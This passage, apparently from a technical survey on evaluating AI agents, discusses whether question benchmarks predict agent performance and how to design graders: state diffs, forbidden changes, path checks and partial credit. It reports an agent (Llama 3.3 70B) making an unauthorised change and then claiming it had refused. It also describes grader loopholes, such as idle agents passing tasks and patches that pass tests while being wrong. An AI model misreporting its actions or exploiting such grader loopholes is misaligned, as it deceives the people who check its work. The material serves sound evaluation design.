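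They therefore generated 1,200 situations in which the answers to the questions did determine the right action. Each contained an ordered list of rules, a history that established which conditions held, and some irrelevant facts. JEV answered the relevant factual questions almost perfectly. Given only a list of the facts and the rules, it chose the right action every time. Given the full history instead, it chose correctly 79.1 percent of the time. Adding its own earlier factual answers to the history raised this to 96.8 percent.

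JEV could read the facts and apply the rules separately, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. A test of either ability alone would have missed this. GPT-6.1, by contrast, scored 92.8 percent from the full history. It had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so its errors came mostly from misreading the facts.

Correct facts helped much less in the original situations, where the questions did not necessarily determine the action, raising JEV's accuracy by 4.0 points. In 644 ALFWorld situations, a fuller list of facts designed for the decision added 5.3 points, while naming the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to the sink, added 16.3 points. JEV had trouble there working out what to do next, which is a different problem from missing a fact or making a simple mistake of inference.

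None of these experiments shows what happens when an agent fails to investigate. The history was fixed and the actions were already listed, so the model had nothing to look up and no command to write.

### Can questions predict how well a model acts?

A model's score on questions might predict how well it will perform as an agent, even if the questions don't test everything that a workspace tests. This would be useful because agent runs are slow and expensive, but the evidence is mixed.

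Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, compared published scores for about a dozen models on two groups of benchmarks. The first group contained general question and coding sets, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The second contained SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, and two parts of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Most correlations between the two groups were weak, and more were negative than positive. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

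The question scores came from base models, before the training that teaches them to follow instructions and use tools. The agent scores came from the finished versions, and that training could have changed the models' ranking a lot.

This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Qin and colleagues also wrote their own questions for base models, and scores on these correlated strongly with scores on SWE-bench Verified. Each question came from a single moment in a successful run by an agent or a person. For example, a model might be given the first steps of a repair and have to choose the next one, or have to pick the faulty passage from a file. The two comparisons used slightly different sets of models because some base versions are not public.

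These questions also have faults. The largest GLM-4.5 base model scored zero at writing the next command in a repair, while the smaller version scored 27 percent. The zero seems more likely to come from a formatting problem than from a complete lack of the skill.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) went further and used ordinary questions unrelated to agent runs. It started with nearly 60,000 items from 19 existing sets, covering logic, coding, web pages, visual puzzles and more. For each of four agent benchmarks, it selected 100 items whose results tracked the agent scores of known models, then fitted a formula to predict agent scores from those results.

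To test the method, they left out each of 14 models in turn, selected the items using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. The predictions were off by 3.8 points on average. The mean rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.81. Running the questions cost about a hundredth as much as getting equally good predictions from a sample of the agent tasks.

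Results were weaker on SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The average error was only 2.1 points, but small errors are easy to get when models score close together. Oddly, according to Song and colleagues, 65 of the 100 chosen items tested visual understanding, although SWE-bench Verified consists of text and code. They suggest that these items separated the strongest models best, while most of the models could already do the coding items.

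*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) instead selects questions for their content. It has 1,000 multiple-choice questions with images or video, 200 in each of five areas: websites, first-person video, games, spatial planning and robotics. People checked every question and kept about 22 percent of the candidates. The researchers then compared the results with those from SpatialWorld, a benchmark in which agents act in simulated environments.

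AgentVQA's spatial planning questions ranked 12 models much as SpatialWorld's physical tasks did, with a correlation of 0.895. AgentVQA's other areas matched SpatialWorld less well. AgentVQA as a whole agreed only moderately with general question sets, with correlations of 0.67 for MMMU-Pro, 0.59 for GPQA Diamond and 0.44 for ChartQA-Pro. A question set seems to predict performance on acting tasks best when both cover the same kind of situation.

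### Why the correlations disagree

The range of models is one reason. If every model in a comparison scores between 86 and 88 on MMLU, then MMLU can hardly put them in order, even if it would easily separate them from much weaker models. Statisticians have a standard formula for this effect. Suppose the correlation among all models is r, and the spread of question scores in the sample is k times their spread among all models. With a linear relation and constant scatter around it, the correlation in the sample is

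r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

With r = 0.8 and k = 0.25, r′ is only 0.32, so a narrow group of models can make a good predictor look poor.

Correlations from small samples are noisy. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent interval around AgentVQA's 0.895 runs from about 0.65 to 0.97, so the relation is real but its strength is uncertain. A true correlation of 0.32 could easily come out negative with only ten or twelve models. The many negative values in Qin and colleagues' comparison are therefore not good evidence that knowledge or mathematics harms an agent, and those values all come from the same few models.

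The choice of items probably matters most. Few of MMLU's questions have anything to do with repairing software, whereas AgentVQA's spatial questions and APTBench's repair questions came from situations like the ones they were meant to predict. PACE kept only items on which known models' results had already tracked their agent scores. Questions chosen in these ways can be quite a good guide to how well a model acts, though questions in general are an unreliable one.

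Predicting a model's software repair score from other tasks does not measure its repair ability. Scores on visual puzzles may predict repair scores because the companies that build strong models make them strong at both. If a developer trained a new model heavily on visual puzzles, its predicted repair score could rise without any improvement in its repairs. Song and colleagues warn that prediction errors may grow for models unlike those used to select the items, and recommend updating that set of models periodically.

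Rank correlations also measure only the order of models, so the correlation would be perfect even if every model lost 50 points when it moved from questions to a workspace. In the SafeActBench comparison, by contrast, the static scores could hardly have ranked the three configurations, because all of them judged supplied actions almost perfectly. The configuration with the lowest static score did best interactively.

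### Reasoning questions inside an agent's harness

Comparing questions with agent tasks changes both the task and the surroundings. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and varied the surroundings. They ran ten models on tasks from seven benchmarks, first with only the tools meant for each benchmark and then with the tools from all the benchmarks. The descriptions of the combined tools alone took up almost 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read.

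One of the seven, MathHay, consists of mathematical questions about facts scattered through long documents. It provides no tools, and the prompt contains everything the model needs, so it is close to a pure reasoning test, with some reading added.

| Model | MathHay alone | MathHay with all tools on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7% | 34.7% |
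| GPT-5 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.0% | 36.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than half its score on questions that needed no tools, while GPT-5 lost nothing. The models in the table are no longer current and newer ones may do better, but the result shows that an agent's harness can affect even its reasoning. A model that answers a question correctly in a bare prompt may fail it when the prompt also contains dozens of tool descriptions, for reasons unrelated to finding facts in a workspace.

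The tools on offer may also affect how well question scores predict agent scores. Li, Ming and colleagues tested the same ten models on three sets of questions about long texts. In their published averages, the rank correlation between scores on those questions and on the agent tasks is 0.37 when all tools are offered and 0.75 when only the intended tools are. Ten models are too few to establish that the difference is real, but the gap is a reason not to assume that 0.37 holds in other settings.

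### Paired runs that tell the causes apart

A failed workspace task doesn't by itself show whether the agent missed a fact, forgot it, misread it or drew the wrong conclusion. A multiple-choice question can test reasoning and some grounding skills, such as finding the right button in a screenshot. In AgentVQA's analysis of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78 percent of the model's errors on website questions were grounding errors, although Gemini itself classified most of the errors. But a question that supplies the screenshot can't test whether the agent would have opened the page.

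To find why an agent failed a task, an examiner can rerun the task with one thing changed and keep the workspace, harness and executable grader the same. This makes it easier to trace a different result to the change.

| Change to the run | What an improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Put the relevant facts in the prompt | The agent had not found the facts or had not kept track of them |
| Let the agent investigate, then restate the facts it has seen before it edits anything | The agent had found the facts but failed to use them |
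| Name the next step without adding facts | The agent lacked a plan |
| Supply a proposed repair for the agent to check and apply | The agent could recognise a repair that it had not managed to write |

For the sales report, the added facts might be that twelve rows repeat an earlier order number and that a repeated number always means the same order. If the agent now repairs report.py, its reasoning was probably sound and the earlier failure was in grounding. If it still writes a program that prints 50, it has a reasoning problem.

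The examiner should also test adding a similar amount of irrelevant information. Li, Krishnan and Padman used this control in their generated situations. Relevant facts raised JEV's accuracy from 79.1 to 97.4 percent, while irrelevant ones lowered it to 75.1 percent. Without this control, the examiner can't rule out that an improvement came from a longer prompt or a reminder to be careful. The examiner should run each version several times, because an agent that fails once may succeed on the next attempt without help.

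Supplying facts unavoidably tells the agent which facts matter. The examiner can avoid this by asking factual questions instead, in a separate copy of the conversation, just before the agent edits the program. The examiner can ask which column identifies an order, how many distinct orders the file contains, and which file the program reads. Wrong answers suggest that the agent lacked or misread the facts. Right answers followed by a wrong repair suggest that the error was in the decision, provided those facts settle what the repair should be.

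Changing the workspace can test whether the agent uses what it finds there. The examiner replaces orders.csv with a file where customers placed many orders for the same amount but no order number repeats, and asks the agent to correct the report only if it counts an order twice. An agent that reads the file should leave report.py unchanged. An agent that adds the usual fix anyway has acted on an assumption, even if the same fix passed every check on the original file.

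## Writing the checks

Once an agent has stopped, a grader can inspect how a program behaves, what data the workspace holds, which steps the agent took, and what it told the user. Most tasks need only one or two of these checks, and which ones usually depends on the instructions. For example, the grader should run the program if the task was to write a working one, or read the booking if the task was to change it.

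### Running the program

For repairs to existing software, the usual rule is SWE-bench's. Let F be the fail-to-pass tests and P the pass-to-pass tests, and let t(s) be 1 if test t passes in workspace state s and 0 if it fails. With s₀ as the starting state and s_T as the final state, the builder first confirms that

t(s₀) = 0 for every t in F, and t(s₀) = 1 for every t in P

After the run, the grader returns

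R = ∏ t(s_T), taken over all t in F and P

The product is 1 only if every test passes.

SWE-bench's tests came with the human fixes. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) needed its own tests because it made 5,545 training tasks by removing working features from open-source projects and asking agents to restore them. A test-writing agent chooses inputs for each requirement in the instructions, runs the original code on them, and records the results. The test requires the recorded value if the instructions specify the output exactly, and otherwise checks only what they state. For example, a test can require a certain type of error without requiring its wording.

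The recorded results also include arbitrary details of the original program. The agent therefore reviews every assertion (a single condition inside a test) and replaces those that depend on exact wording, incidental order or internal structure. Ye and colleagues discard a task if one of its assertions relies on a private part of the code and can't be replaced by a check of behaviour.

Hand-written tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of. With a reference solution, a grader can instead generate random inputs, run both the agent's program and the reference on them, and compare the outputs. This is called fuzz testing. A program that is wrong on a share q of the inputs passes n such tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so one that is wrong on 5 percent of inputs has less than a 1 percent chance of passing 100 tests.

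But q depends on how the generator makes its inputs. Suppose the generator for the sales report writes 200 rows per file and draws each order number at random from a million possibilities. Only about 2 percent of the files would contain a repeated order, and the untouched program handles all the others correctly. It would pass all of 100 such tests about one time in seven. If the generator instead copied a few earlier rows into every file, the program would fail the first test.

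Zhu and colleagues ask for test inputs that cover edge cases and every relevant kind of variation, and that affect the output. Their example is relu, a function that returns 0 for any negative number, so random negative inputs can't distinguish a correct relu from a program that always returns 0.

Some behaviour appears only when a whole system is running, so testing it requires an end-to-end test. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that edit games in Roblox Studio, a program for building online games. One example request is to make a player's health start recovering two seconds after an injury, at ten points per second. To check this, a grader has to start the game, injure a player and watch the health value.

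Their checks come in two phases, one that reads the edited scene and one that starts a play session with simulated player input. A task passes only if all its phases pass. Simpler requests don't need a play session. For example, to check that every light in a school starts switched on, the grader only has to read the stored settings.

End-to-end tests are slow, and timing or network delays can make the same work pass on one run and fail on the next. They are still worth using when the instructions describe behavior that a user would see.

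### Comparing the final state with a target

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* uses a hotel booking to introduce a test system for business agents. A customer wants a quiet room away from elevators and ice machines. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. A grader that reads only the reply might pass this run.

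ThinkingBox instead compares the database with a prepared one, in which the booking contains the request and the support ticket is solved with the right resolution code. It computes a hash of each database, a short code that for practical purposes is the same only if the contents are identical. If s* is the prepared state and h the hash, the rule is

R = 1 if h(s_T) = h(s*), and 0 otherwise

This is quick to write and covers every field, but it's sound only under certain conditions. Zhu and colleagues list three for any comparison of states.

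The target has to cover every end state a successful agent could reach. A person would accept "quiet room, not near the elevators or ice machines" on the booking, but its hash would differ from the prepared text's hash. A single target therefore suits tasks where the tools or instructions allow only one way to record the result. For other tasks, the builder can list several targets or test the important fields separately.

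The comparison also has to cover what should have stayed the same. A hash of the whole database does this automatically, but a check of a few chosen fields can miss changes elsewhere. In some systems an agent can damage more than the data, so the grader in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) also compares user roles, access rules, settings and retention periods. The type of a value can matter too. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes a run in which everything the user could see was correct and the only error was the type of a stored field, as when a program saves a number as text.

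Finally, the target has to be hard to reach by accident. Many of τ-bench's airline tasks don't meet this condition because their target is the starting state. The quiet-room target is much harder to reach by accident because it requires the right text on the right booking and two correct entries on the ticket.

### Required and forbidden changes

A state diff, the list of what changed during a run, gives the builder more freedom than a single target. Srivastava (2026), in *CFAgentBench*, uses one to grade agents on simulated finance software for a construction company. Each run has six steps:

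1. Reset: the harness starts the applications the task needs and restores their fixed starting data.
2. Snapshot: it saves the complete state of each application.
3. Run: the agent works through the applications' own tools.
4. Snapshot: the harness saves the state again.
5. Diff: each application lists the differences between its two snapshots.
6. Grade: the grader compares those differences with the changes the task requires and forbids, and searches the reply for any statement the agent had to make.

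In one task, a building job has a new change worth $101,700. The agent must work out whether the customer is paying for it, which would raise both the contract value and the budget, or it is an internal transfer, which affects only the budget. It must then enter the change and leave it pending for a manager. The workspace must end up with one new record for that job, with that amount, no increase in the contract value, and the status "pending". The agent must not approve the record or raise the contract value, and its reply must state which kind of change it was.

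Srivastava took the pattern of required and forbidden changes from AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) note in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the ThinkingBox paper, that AppWorld's tests also accept different solutions to the same task. Without the list of forbidden changes, an agent could make the required changes along with several wrong ones, such as posting an accounting entry nobody asked for, and still pass.

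If Δ is the set of changes in the diff, E the required changes and B the forbidden ones, a run passes when

E ⊆ Δ and B ∩ Δ = ∅

B is the weak point because it contains only what the builder foresaw. With only the two prohibitions above, an agent could enter the change correctly, delete a supplier, and still pass. Prohibitions are also easier to write in English than in code. CFAgentBench has 1,014 task specifications, but Srivastava had turned only a core set of 40 into working graders.

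Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, forbid everything that the task doesn't require. Their grader compares all database tables before and after the run, matches rows by their identifying key, and sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified rows. If I is the set of changes to fields that the grader ignores, such as the time of the last update, a run passes when

E ⊆ Δ and Δ ⊆ E ∪ I

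One task concerns two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The agent must delete the copy that somebody misfiled in the main folder and add the tag "Latin_America" to the other. Two assertions describe this:

| Kind of change | Conditions | Number required |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted file | Name contains "crisis"; located in the main folder | 1 |
| Updated file | Name contains "crisis"; tags contain "Latin_America" | 1 |

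An agent that does both but also deletes an unrelated file scores zero, although no one had to write a rule about that file.

There is good evidence that goal checks miss this kind of damage. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), Khurdi ran agents on a simulated company helpdesk where one task involved a system change that needed a board's approval. The existing grader checked whether the agent had reopened an incident and whether the change still had its original status. Khurdi compared the full database before and after each run and found 58 runs with changes outside the task's scope. The existing grader failed the 37 runs in which the agent had altered the status, but passed the other 21, in which the agent had altered something else, such as the description or the implementation plan.

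Some of those edits may be minor, and Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage, so the counts don't show how common damage is in ordinary work. But the goal checks could not have caught any of the 21, because they didn't cover the fields involved. The agents' replies would not have been reliable either, since in 12 of 16 runs Llama 3.3 70B made the change and then wrote that it had refused.

Agent-Diff's rule suits a database where the builder knows every field that changes on its own. Pysklo and colleagues reviewed each task's ignore list by hand. On a desktop, programs constantly write logs and temporary files, and that list could become unmanageable, so a list of forbidden changes is more practical.

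### Properties of every correct result

Sometimes the builder can't list the acceptable end states but knows something that must be true of all of them. *AgentMercury* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) generated 4,783 simulated businesses with rules that span several services. For example, if one service has recorded a certain event, another must contain a matching record. The software doesn't enforce these rules, so the agent has to find them in the company's documents and follow them. After the run, the grader queries the databases to check whether the rules hold.

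For the sales report, three properties would be enough to define a correct program:

- Adding a second copy of an existing row leaves the total the same.
- Changing the order of the rows leaves the total the same.
- If no order number repeats, the total is the sum of all amounts.

Removing the extra copies turns any file with exact repeats into one without them, so together these rules determine the total for every such file. A grader could test the rules without knowing any correct total. But each rule is weak alone, since a program that always prints 0 satisfies the first two. Properties are most useful for tasks with many valid results, such as making a timetable in which no teacher may have two classes at once.

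### Tasks that begin half finished

Many benchmarks start from a tidy workspace, but *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests command-line agents on work left incomplete, out of date or contradictory. It generates each task from a template, filling in details such as a city or a date. It produces the starting state, the instructions, a reference series of commands and the checks together, so that the checks fit what is already in the workspace.

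In one ClawForge task, something is wrong with the preparations for a release in Seattle, and the task list contains an outdated follow-up item. The agent has to notice the outdated item, retire it, create the corrected one, and add a matching calendar event. A grader that checked only for the new item and the event would pass an agent that never examined the list and left two conflicting items on it. ClawForge also requires the old item to be gone.

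In other tasks, the item the user wants already exists and the agent should leave it alone. A check that requires the diff to show one added item would fail an agent that correctly added nothing. The builder can either work out the required changes from the starting state or check that exactly one such item exists at the end.

Lai and colleagues tested seven models, all from spring 2026 or earlier. All seven avoided duplicates in at least 95 percent of the relevant tasks, but none replaced wrong items correctly in more than about 17 percent. Scores for resuming interrupted work ranged from 17 to 90 percent, depending largely on whether the model inspected the existing state before acting.

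### Checking the path

The checks so far cover only the final state, not how the agent reached it. That is not enough for tasks where an agent can reach a correct end state improperly, such as by reading confidential files, making a payment without approval, or deleting a customer's record and then restoring it. SafeActBench goes beyond the final state by failing an agent that acts before establishing every required fact.

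*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes checking each write separately. The grader extracts the successful writes from the log, replays them from the starting state, and compares each with a list of what the user authorised. Deleting and then restoring the record would show up as two unauthorised writes.

CFAgentBench applies a narrower rule to payments, payroll and official filings. The tool for such an action checks the details, logs the call without carrying it out, and returns a message that the action awaits human approval. The grader then reads the log. An agent passes if it prepares the right payment and stops there, but fails if it executes the payment, even with the correct amount and recipient.

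Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, checks what an agent looked at before it answered. One kind of question asks whether something is missing, such as a written review of a certain incident. A "no" earns full marks only if the agent searched the places where the review would be. Another kind asks what an employee could have known on a given date, and the agent may not use later documents or ones that the employee had no right to open. The combined score is

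S = (w_a · S_answer + w_t · S_path) · (1 − v)²

where v is the share of tool calls that broke a rule. For questions about missing items, the path has a weight of 0.7 and the answer 0.3. If half the calls break a rule, the score falls to a quarter.

A control experiment supports this better than Flynt's three worked examples, where the agent's answer was always wrong and a comparison with the correct answer would have caught the error. Without access to any documents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still got an average answer score of 0.487 on the 39 questions about missing items, higher than its 0.359 with access. An agent can evidently answer yes-or-no questions correctly without any evidence.

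The record can show that an agent opened a document, but not that the agent used the document, and it omits anything the agent learned from its prompt.

Path checks can become too narrow. Microsoft describes a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order: fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, change the booking, update the ticket. An agent that reads the ticket first, or skips the profile because it doesn't need it, would fail the test even if it did the job. A builder should therefore require or forbid particular steps only when the instructions do.

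The agent's steps are still worth recording for diagnosis. In scene-editing tasks, Turkel and colleagues found that runs in which the agent inspected all the relevant objects before changing them passed 13.4 percentage points more often than runs in which it inspected none, with task and model held fixed. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.2 to 25.7 points.

### Asking a model about meaning

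In the quiet-room task, the agent must also tell the customer that the hotel can't guarantee the request. There are too many ways to say this for a string rule to cover, so ThinkingBox asks a language model whether the response says the preference is subject to availability. The run passes only if the answer is yes and the databases match.

The question works because the reply contains everything needed to answer it. A model judge that sees only the reply can't check whether the booking changed. Flynt gave two models an agent's confident report that a page did not exist, without the correct answer or any record of what the agent had searched. The models scored the report 0.90 and 0.85, although the page existed.

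A builder should therefore check everything in the workspace with code and use a judge only to assess the meaning of text. Few tasks need a judge. Li, Ko and colleagues use a judge in 30 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, and none of CFAgentBench's 40 working graders uses one.

### All or nothing, or partial credit

ThinkingBox combines its checks by multiplying them:

R = ∏ cᵢ(s_T, e, τ)

Each check cᵢ returns 0 or 1 and may use the final state, the list of effects e, or the record of the run. If any check fails, the result is 0, and this grading becomes harsh as tasks grow.

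The alternative is a weighted average. If check i gives a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and has weight wᵢ, the task score is

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

ClawForge reports both the share of tasks completed and the average partial score, and the two rank the models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, 45.3 percent, with an average partial score of 0.787. GPT-5.3-Codex more often got close without finishing, completing 40.6 percent but earning the highest partial score, 0.824.

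The choice of score can also change an experiment's result. When Pysklo and colleagues gave agents the relevant documentation, the share of tasks completed rose by 7.0 points, a clear improvement. The weighted score rose by only 2.4 points, and they estimated a 73 percent probability that this gain was real.

Partial credit can reward a run that did something unacceptable. In the construction task, the weights are 0.5 for classifying the change correctly, 0.3 for its effect on the contract and budget, and 0.2 for leaving it pending. Under these weights alone, an agent that got the first two right but approved a $101,700 change without authority would still score 0.8. Agent-Diff avoids this by setting the whole task's score to zero after any unexplained change, even if the agent satisfied eight of ten assertions.

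A check can also reward doing nothing. "orders.csv is unchanged" is true before the agent starts, so if it counted as one of four equal checks, an idle agent would get 25 percent. An agent should be able to lose points on conditions that already hold at the start, but not earn any.

An all-or-nothing score is the better headline figure when someone will rely on the work without checking it, because a nearly correct refund still gives the customer the wrong amount. Partial scores help developers see where agents stop.

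### A grader for the sales report

The sales report needs tests of behaviour and one check of state. The grader keeps the original orders.csv and two further files that the agent never sees:

| Hidden file A: order, amount | Hidden file B: order, amount |
|---|---|
| 701, 20 | 801, 40 |
| 702, 35 | 802, 40 |
| 701, 20 | 803, 15 |
| 703, 35 | 804, 25 |
| 704, 10 | |
| 702, 35 | |
| 701, 20 | |
| **Correct total: 100** | **Correct total: 120** |

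In pseudocode, the whole grader is short:

```
grade(workspace):
    if contents(workspace/orders.csv) != ORIGINAL: return 0     # 1

    for data, total in [(ORIGINAL, 9400),                       # 2
                        (HIDDEN_A, 100),                        # 3
                        (HIDDEN_B, 120)]:                       # 4
        box = fresh_copy(workspace)                             # 5
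        write data to box/orders.csv                            # 6
        result = run "python report.py" in box, 10 seconds      # 7
        if result crashed or timed out: return 0                # 8
        if number(result.output) != total: return 0             # 9
        if contents(box/orders.csv) != data: return 0           # 10

    return 1
```

The function number() reads the printed figure and ignores the comma, so "9,400" and "9400" count as the same. Lines 6 and 7 only set up and run each test. The others catch different mistakes:

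| Line | What it catches |
|---|---|
| 1 | An agent that deleted the repeated rows from orders.csv instead of repairing the program |
| 2 | A program that still counts repeated orders in the original file |
| 3 | A program that prints a fixed total or assumes that every order costs 50 dollars |
| 4 | A repair that breaks on files without repeats, for example by crashing when there is nothing to skip |
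| 5 | A program that saves a result during one test and reuses it in the next |
| 8 | A program that doesn't run or never finishes |
| 9 | A wrong total, on any of the three files |
| 10 | A program that gets the right total by rewriting orders.csv whenever it runs |

Line 5 also protects the evidence. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that reset the agent's database, replayed the reference solution in it to compute the target, and left the resulting changes there. A failed run could then pass the database check if it was scored a second time. A grader that works on copies avoids this because it leaves the agent's database unchanged.

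These are the totals that different versions of report.py would print:

| Version of report.py | Original file | Hidden A | Hidden B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 10,000 | 175 | 120 | fail |
| Skips repeated order numbers | 9,400 | 100 | 120 | pass |
| Always prints "9,400" | 9,400 | 9,400 | 9,400 | fail |
| Skips repeated amounts | 50 | 65 | 80 | fail |
| Counts distinct orders and multiplies by 50 | 9,400 | 200 | 200 | fail |

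The untouched program fails on the first two files and passes on the third, so the first two are fail-to-pass tests and the third is a pass-to-pass test. The program that multiplies by 50 fails only on the hidden files.

The grader doesn't read the source code, and it ignores new files in the workspace. Agent-Diff's stricter rule would fail an agent that moved the counting into a second file or left a test script behind, even though the instructions don't forbid either.

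## When the grader accepts wrong work

A grader that runs programs only on the original orders.csv will accept one that always prints 9,400. It will also accept a program that adds up every row and subtracts 600, or one that takes 94 percent of the sum, although neither uses the order numbers. Each test checks a program's behavior on only one input, so any finite set of tests will pass some faulty programs.

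### Patches that fit the tests

Researchers in automated program repair faced this problem long before language models could write useful code. Their systems generated many variants of a faulty program, tested each, and kept one that passed. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* and call a patch that passes the tests "plausible". A correct patch must also behave as intended on inputs the tests don't cover.

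Qi and colleagues reran patches that earlier systems had produced. Some passed the tests but broke other functions of the program. Others had only seemed to pass, because the grading scripts checked a weak substitute for the right output. Smith and colleagues used one set of tests to guide the repair and an independent set to judge it. Better guiding tests led to better results on the independent set. Patches by beginner programmers also fitted the guiding tests too closely, so the problem isn't limited to machines.

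Long and Rinard examined the patches that two repair systems could produce. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Suppose that a share c of the candidates is correct and a share w is wrong but passes. A system that tries candidates in random order and stops at the first pass ends with a correct patch with probability

c / (c + w)

With 100 wrong passing patches for each correct one, about 1 percent of passing patches are correct, and a faster computer doesn't improve that. Language models propose much better candidates than these systems did, so the ratio of wrong to correct passing patches is far lower, though still not zero.

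### Cases that no test covers

The programmers who wrote SWE-bench's tests had their own fix in mind and could hardly foresee every way another fix might go wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which agents passed with wrong patches on 7.7 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection, and on 5.2 percent in SWE-bench Verified. Because agents near the top of the leaderboard score close together, these wrong passes were enough to put 24 percent of the top 50 positions out of order.

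Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that a stronger set of tests has since rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The earlier figure is a share of tasks and this one is a share of passing patches, so the difference between them doesn't show that the problem grew fourfold.

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, but tests for sets of training tasks are still collected the same way, and there, passing a wrong patch rewards the model for writing it. Zhang and colleagues measured how often wrong patches pass in the widely used training set SWE-Gym. They used 512 of its tasks, after an audit to remove or repair tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. A 9-billion-parameter model attempted each task eight times and produced 1,854 distinct passing patches.

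Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then labelled every patch without seeing the tests or the reference solution. A model that labelled a patch incorrect also had to write a script to expose the error. The researchers ran these scripts on the original code, the reference solution and the patch. If o, g and p are the three outputs, a script counted as a counterexample when

o = g ≠ p

A grader can accept a patch that changes existing behavior that the correct fix preserves. In one task from pandas, a Python library for data tables, a patch passed every test but ignored one of the function's existing options.

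Both models labelled 656 patches incorrect. Zhang and colleagues counted only the 484 with a working counterexample as false acceptances, which is 26.1 percent of all passing patches. Of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, 224 had at least one false acceptance, so the problem was not confined to a few bad tasks.

The true share could be higher or lower. The rule misses a patch that breaks nothing but repairs only half of the reported problem, because the original code and the reference solution give different outputs for the unrepaired half. But when two of the researchers checked 15 of the false acceptances without seeing the verdicts, one judged 10 incorrect and the other 12, so some of the 484 may differ from the reference in ways that don't matter. The figure also comes from a small model, and a stronger one might write fewer wrong patches that pass.

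Random test inputs won't catch a bug if they all miss the case that triggers it. KernelBench tests agents on writing kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. It compares each kernel's output with a reference on arrays of random numbers. Its generator varied the numbers but not the arrays' shapes or memory layouts, so a kernel that worked for only one shape could pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published set of kernels and found that the benchmark had overestimated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

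### Targets that an idle agent meets

An agent can also pass by doing nothing, if the expected final state is the same as the starting state. Zhu and colleagues' agent, which sends only empty replies, passed 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks this way. An agent based on GPT-4o that tried to help the customers scored 35 percent. The empty-reply agent passed 6 percent of the retail tasks.

Princeton HAL, which runs a leaderboard for agents, says on its *Benchmark* page that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults. It now offers a cleaned set of the other 26, which excludes tasks with wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions, answers that contradict the policy, or flights on dates that have passed. In March 2026, the maintainers of Yao and colleagues' benchmark released corrected tasks as τ³-bench.

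HAL's list of faults doesn't include tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, and this problem remained after the corrections. *Veritas* (2026), a study of graders from November, examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. The banking tasks were added in the March release, so the study probably used the corrected versions. In 24 airline tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged. In 23 of these, the grader also doesn't check the agent's messages for specific information, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

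When the policy forbids a customer's request, the agent should refuse it, so the builder can't rule out idle agents by requiring a change. The builder could instead require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why the airline can't help. If that is too much work, the builder can report these tasks separately, so that an idle agent scores zero on the rest.

### A sign of success without the success

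Some graders check for a usual sign of success that can also appear without it. Zhu and colleagues found an example in CVE-Bench, which tests how well agents attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log. A command can appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere in the query. This flaw raised measured success by 32.5 percentage points.

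Benchmarks for repairing security flaws often have the same weakness. They check that the repaired program no longer crashes on a proof of concept, an input that crashed the faulty version. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) compared this check with a more demanding one on 112 real bugs. They took patches from three Claude models and ran the tests that each project's developers had added with their own fix.

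| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the older tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 nearly solves the benchmark if the grader checks only whether the crash is gone. About a third of the patches that pass this check fail the developers' tests, and the projects' older tests catch few of those.

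A bug in PHP shows how tests can accept a wrong patch. The function range(), which builds a list of values between two limits, crashed when one limit was a number and the other an empty list. The developers corrected the rule for handling limits of different types. Le and colleagues contrast this fix with a more defensive patch that, at the point where the crash occurred, raises an error if either limit is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the older tests. But the defensive patch also rejects a number paired with a numeral in quotation marks, which PHP is supposed to accept, and only the newer test catches this mistake.

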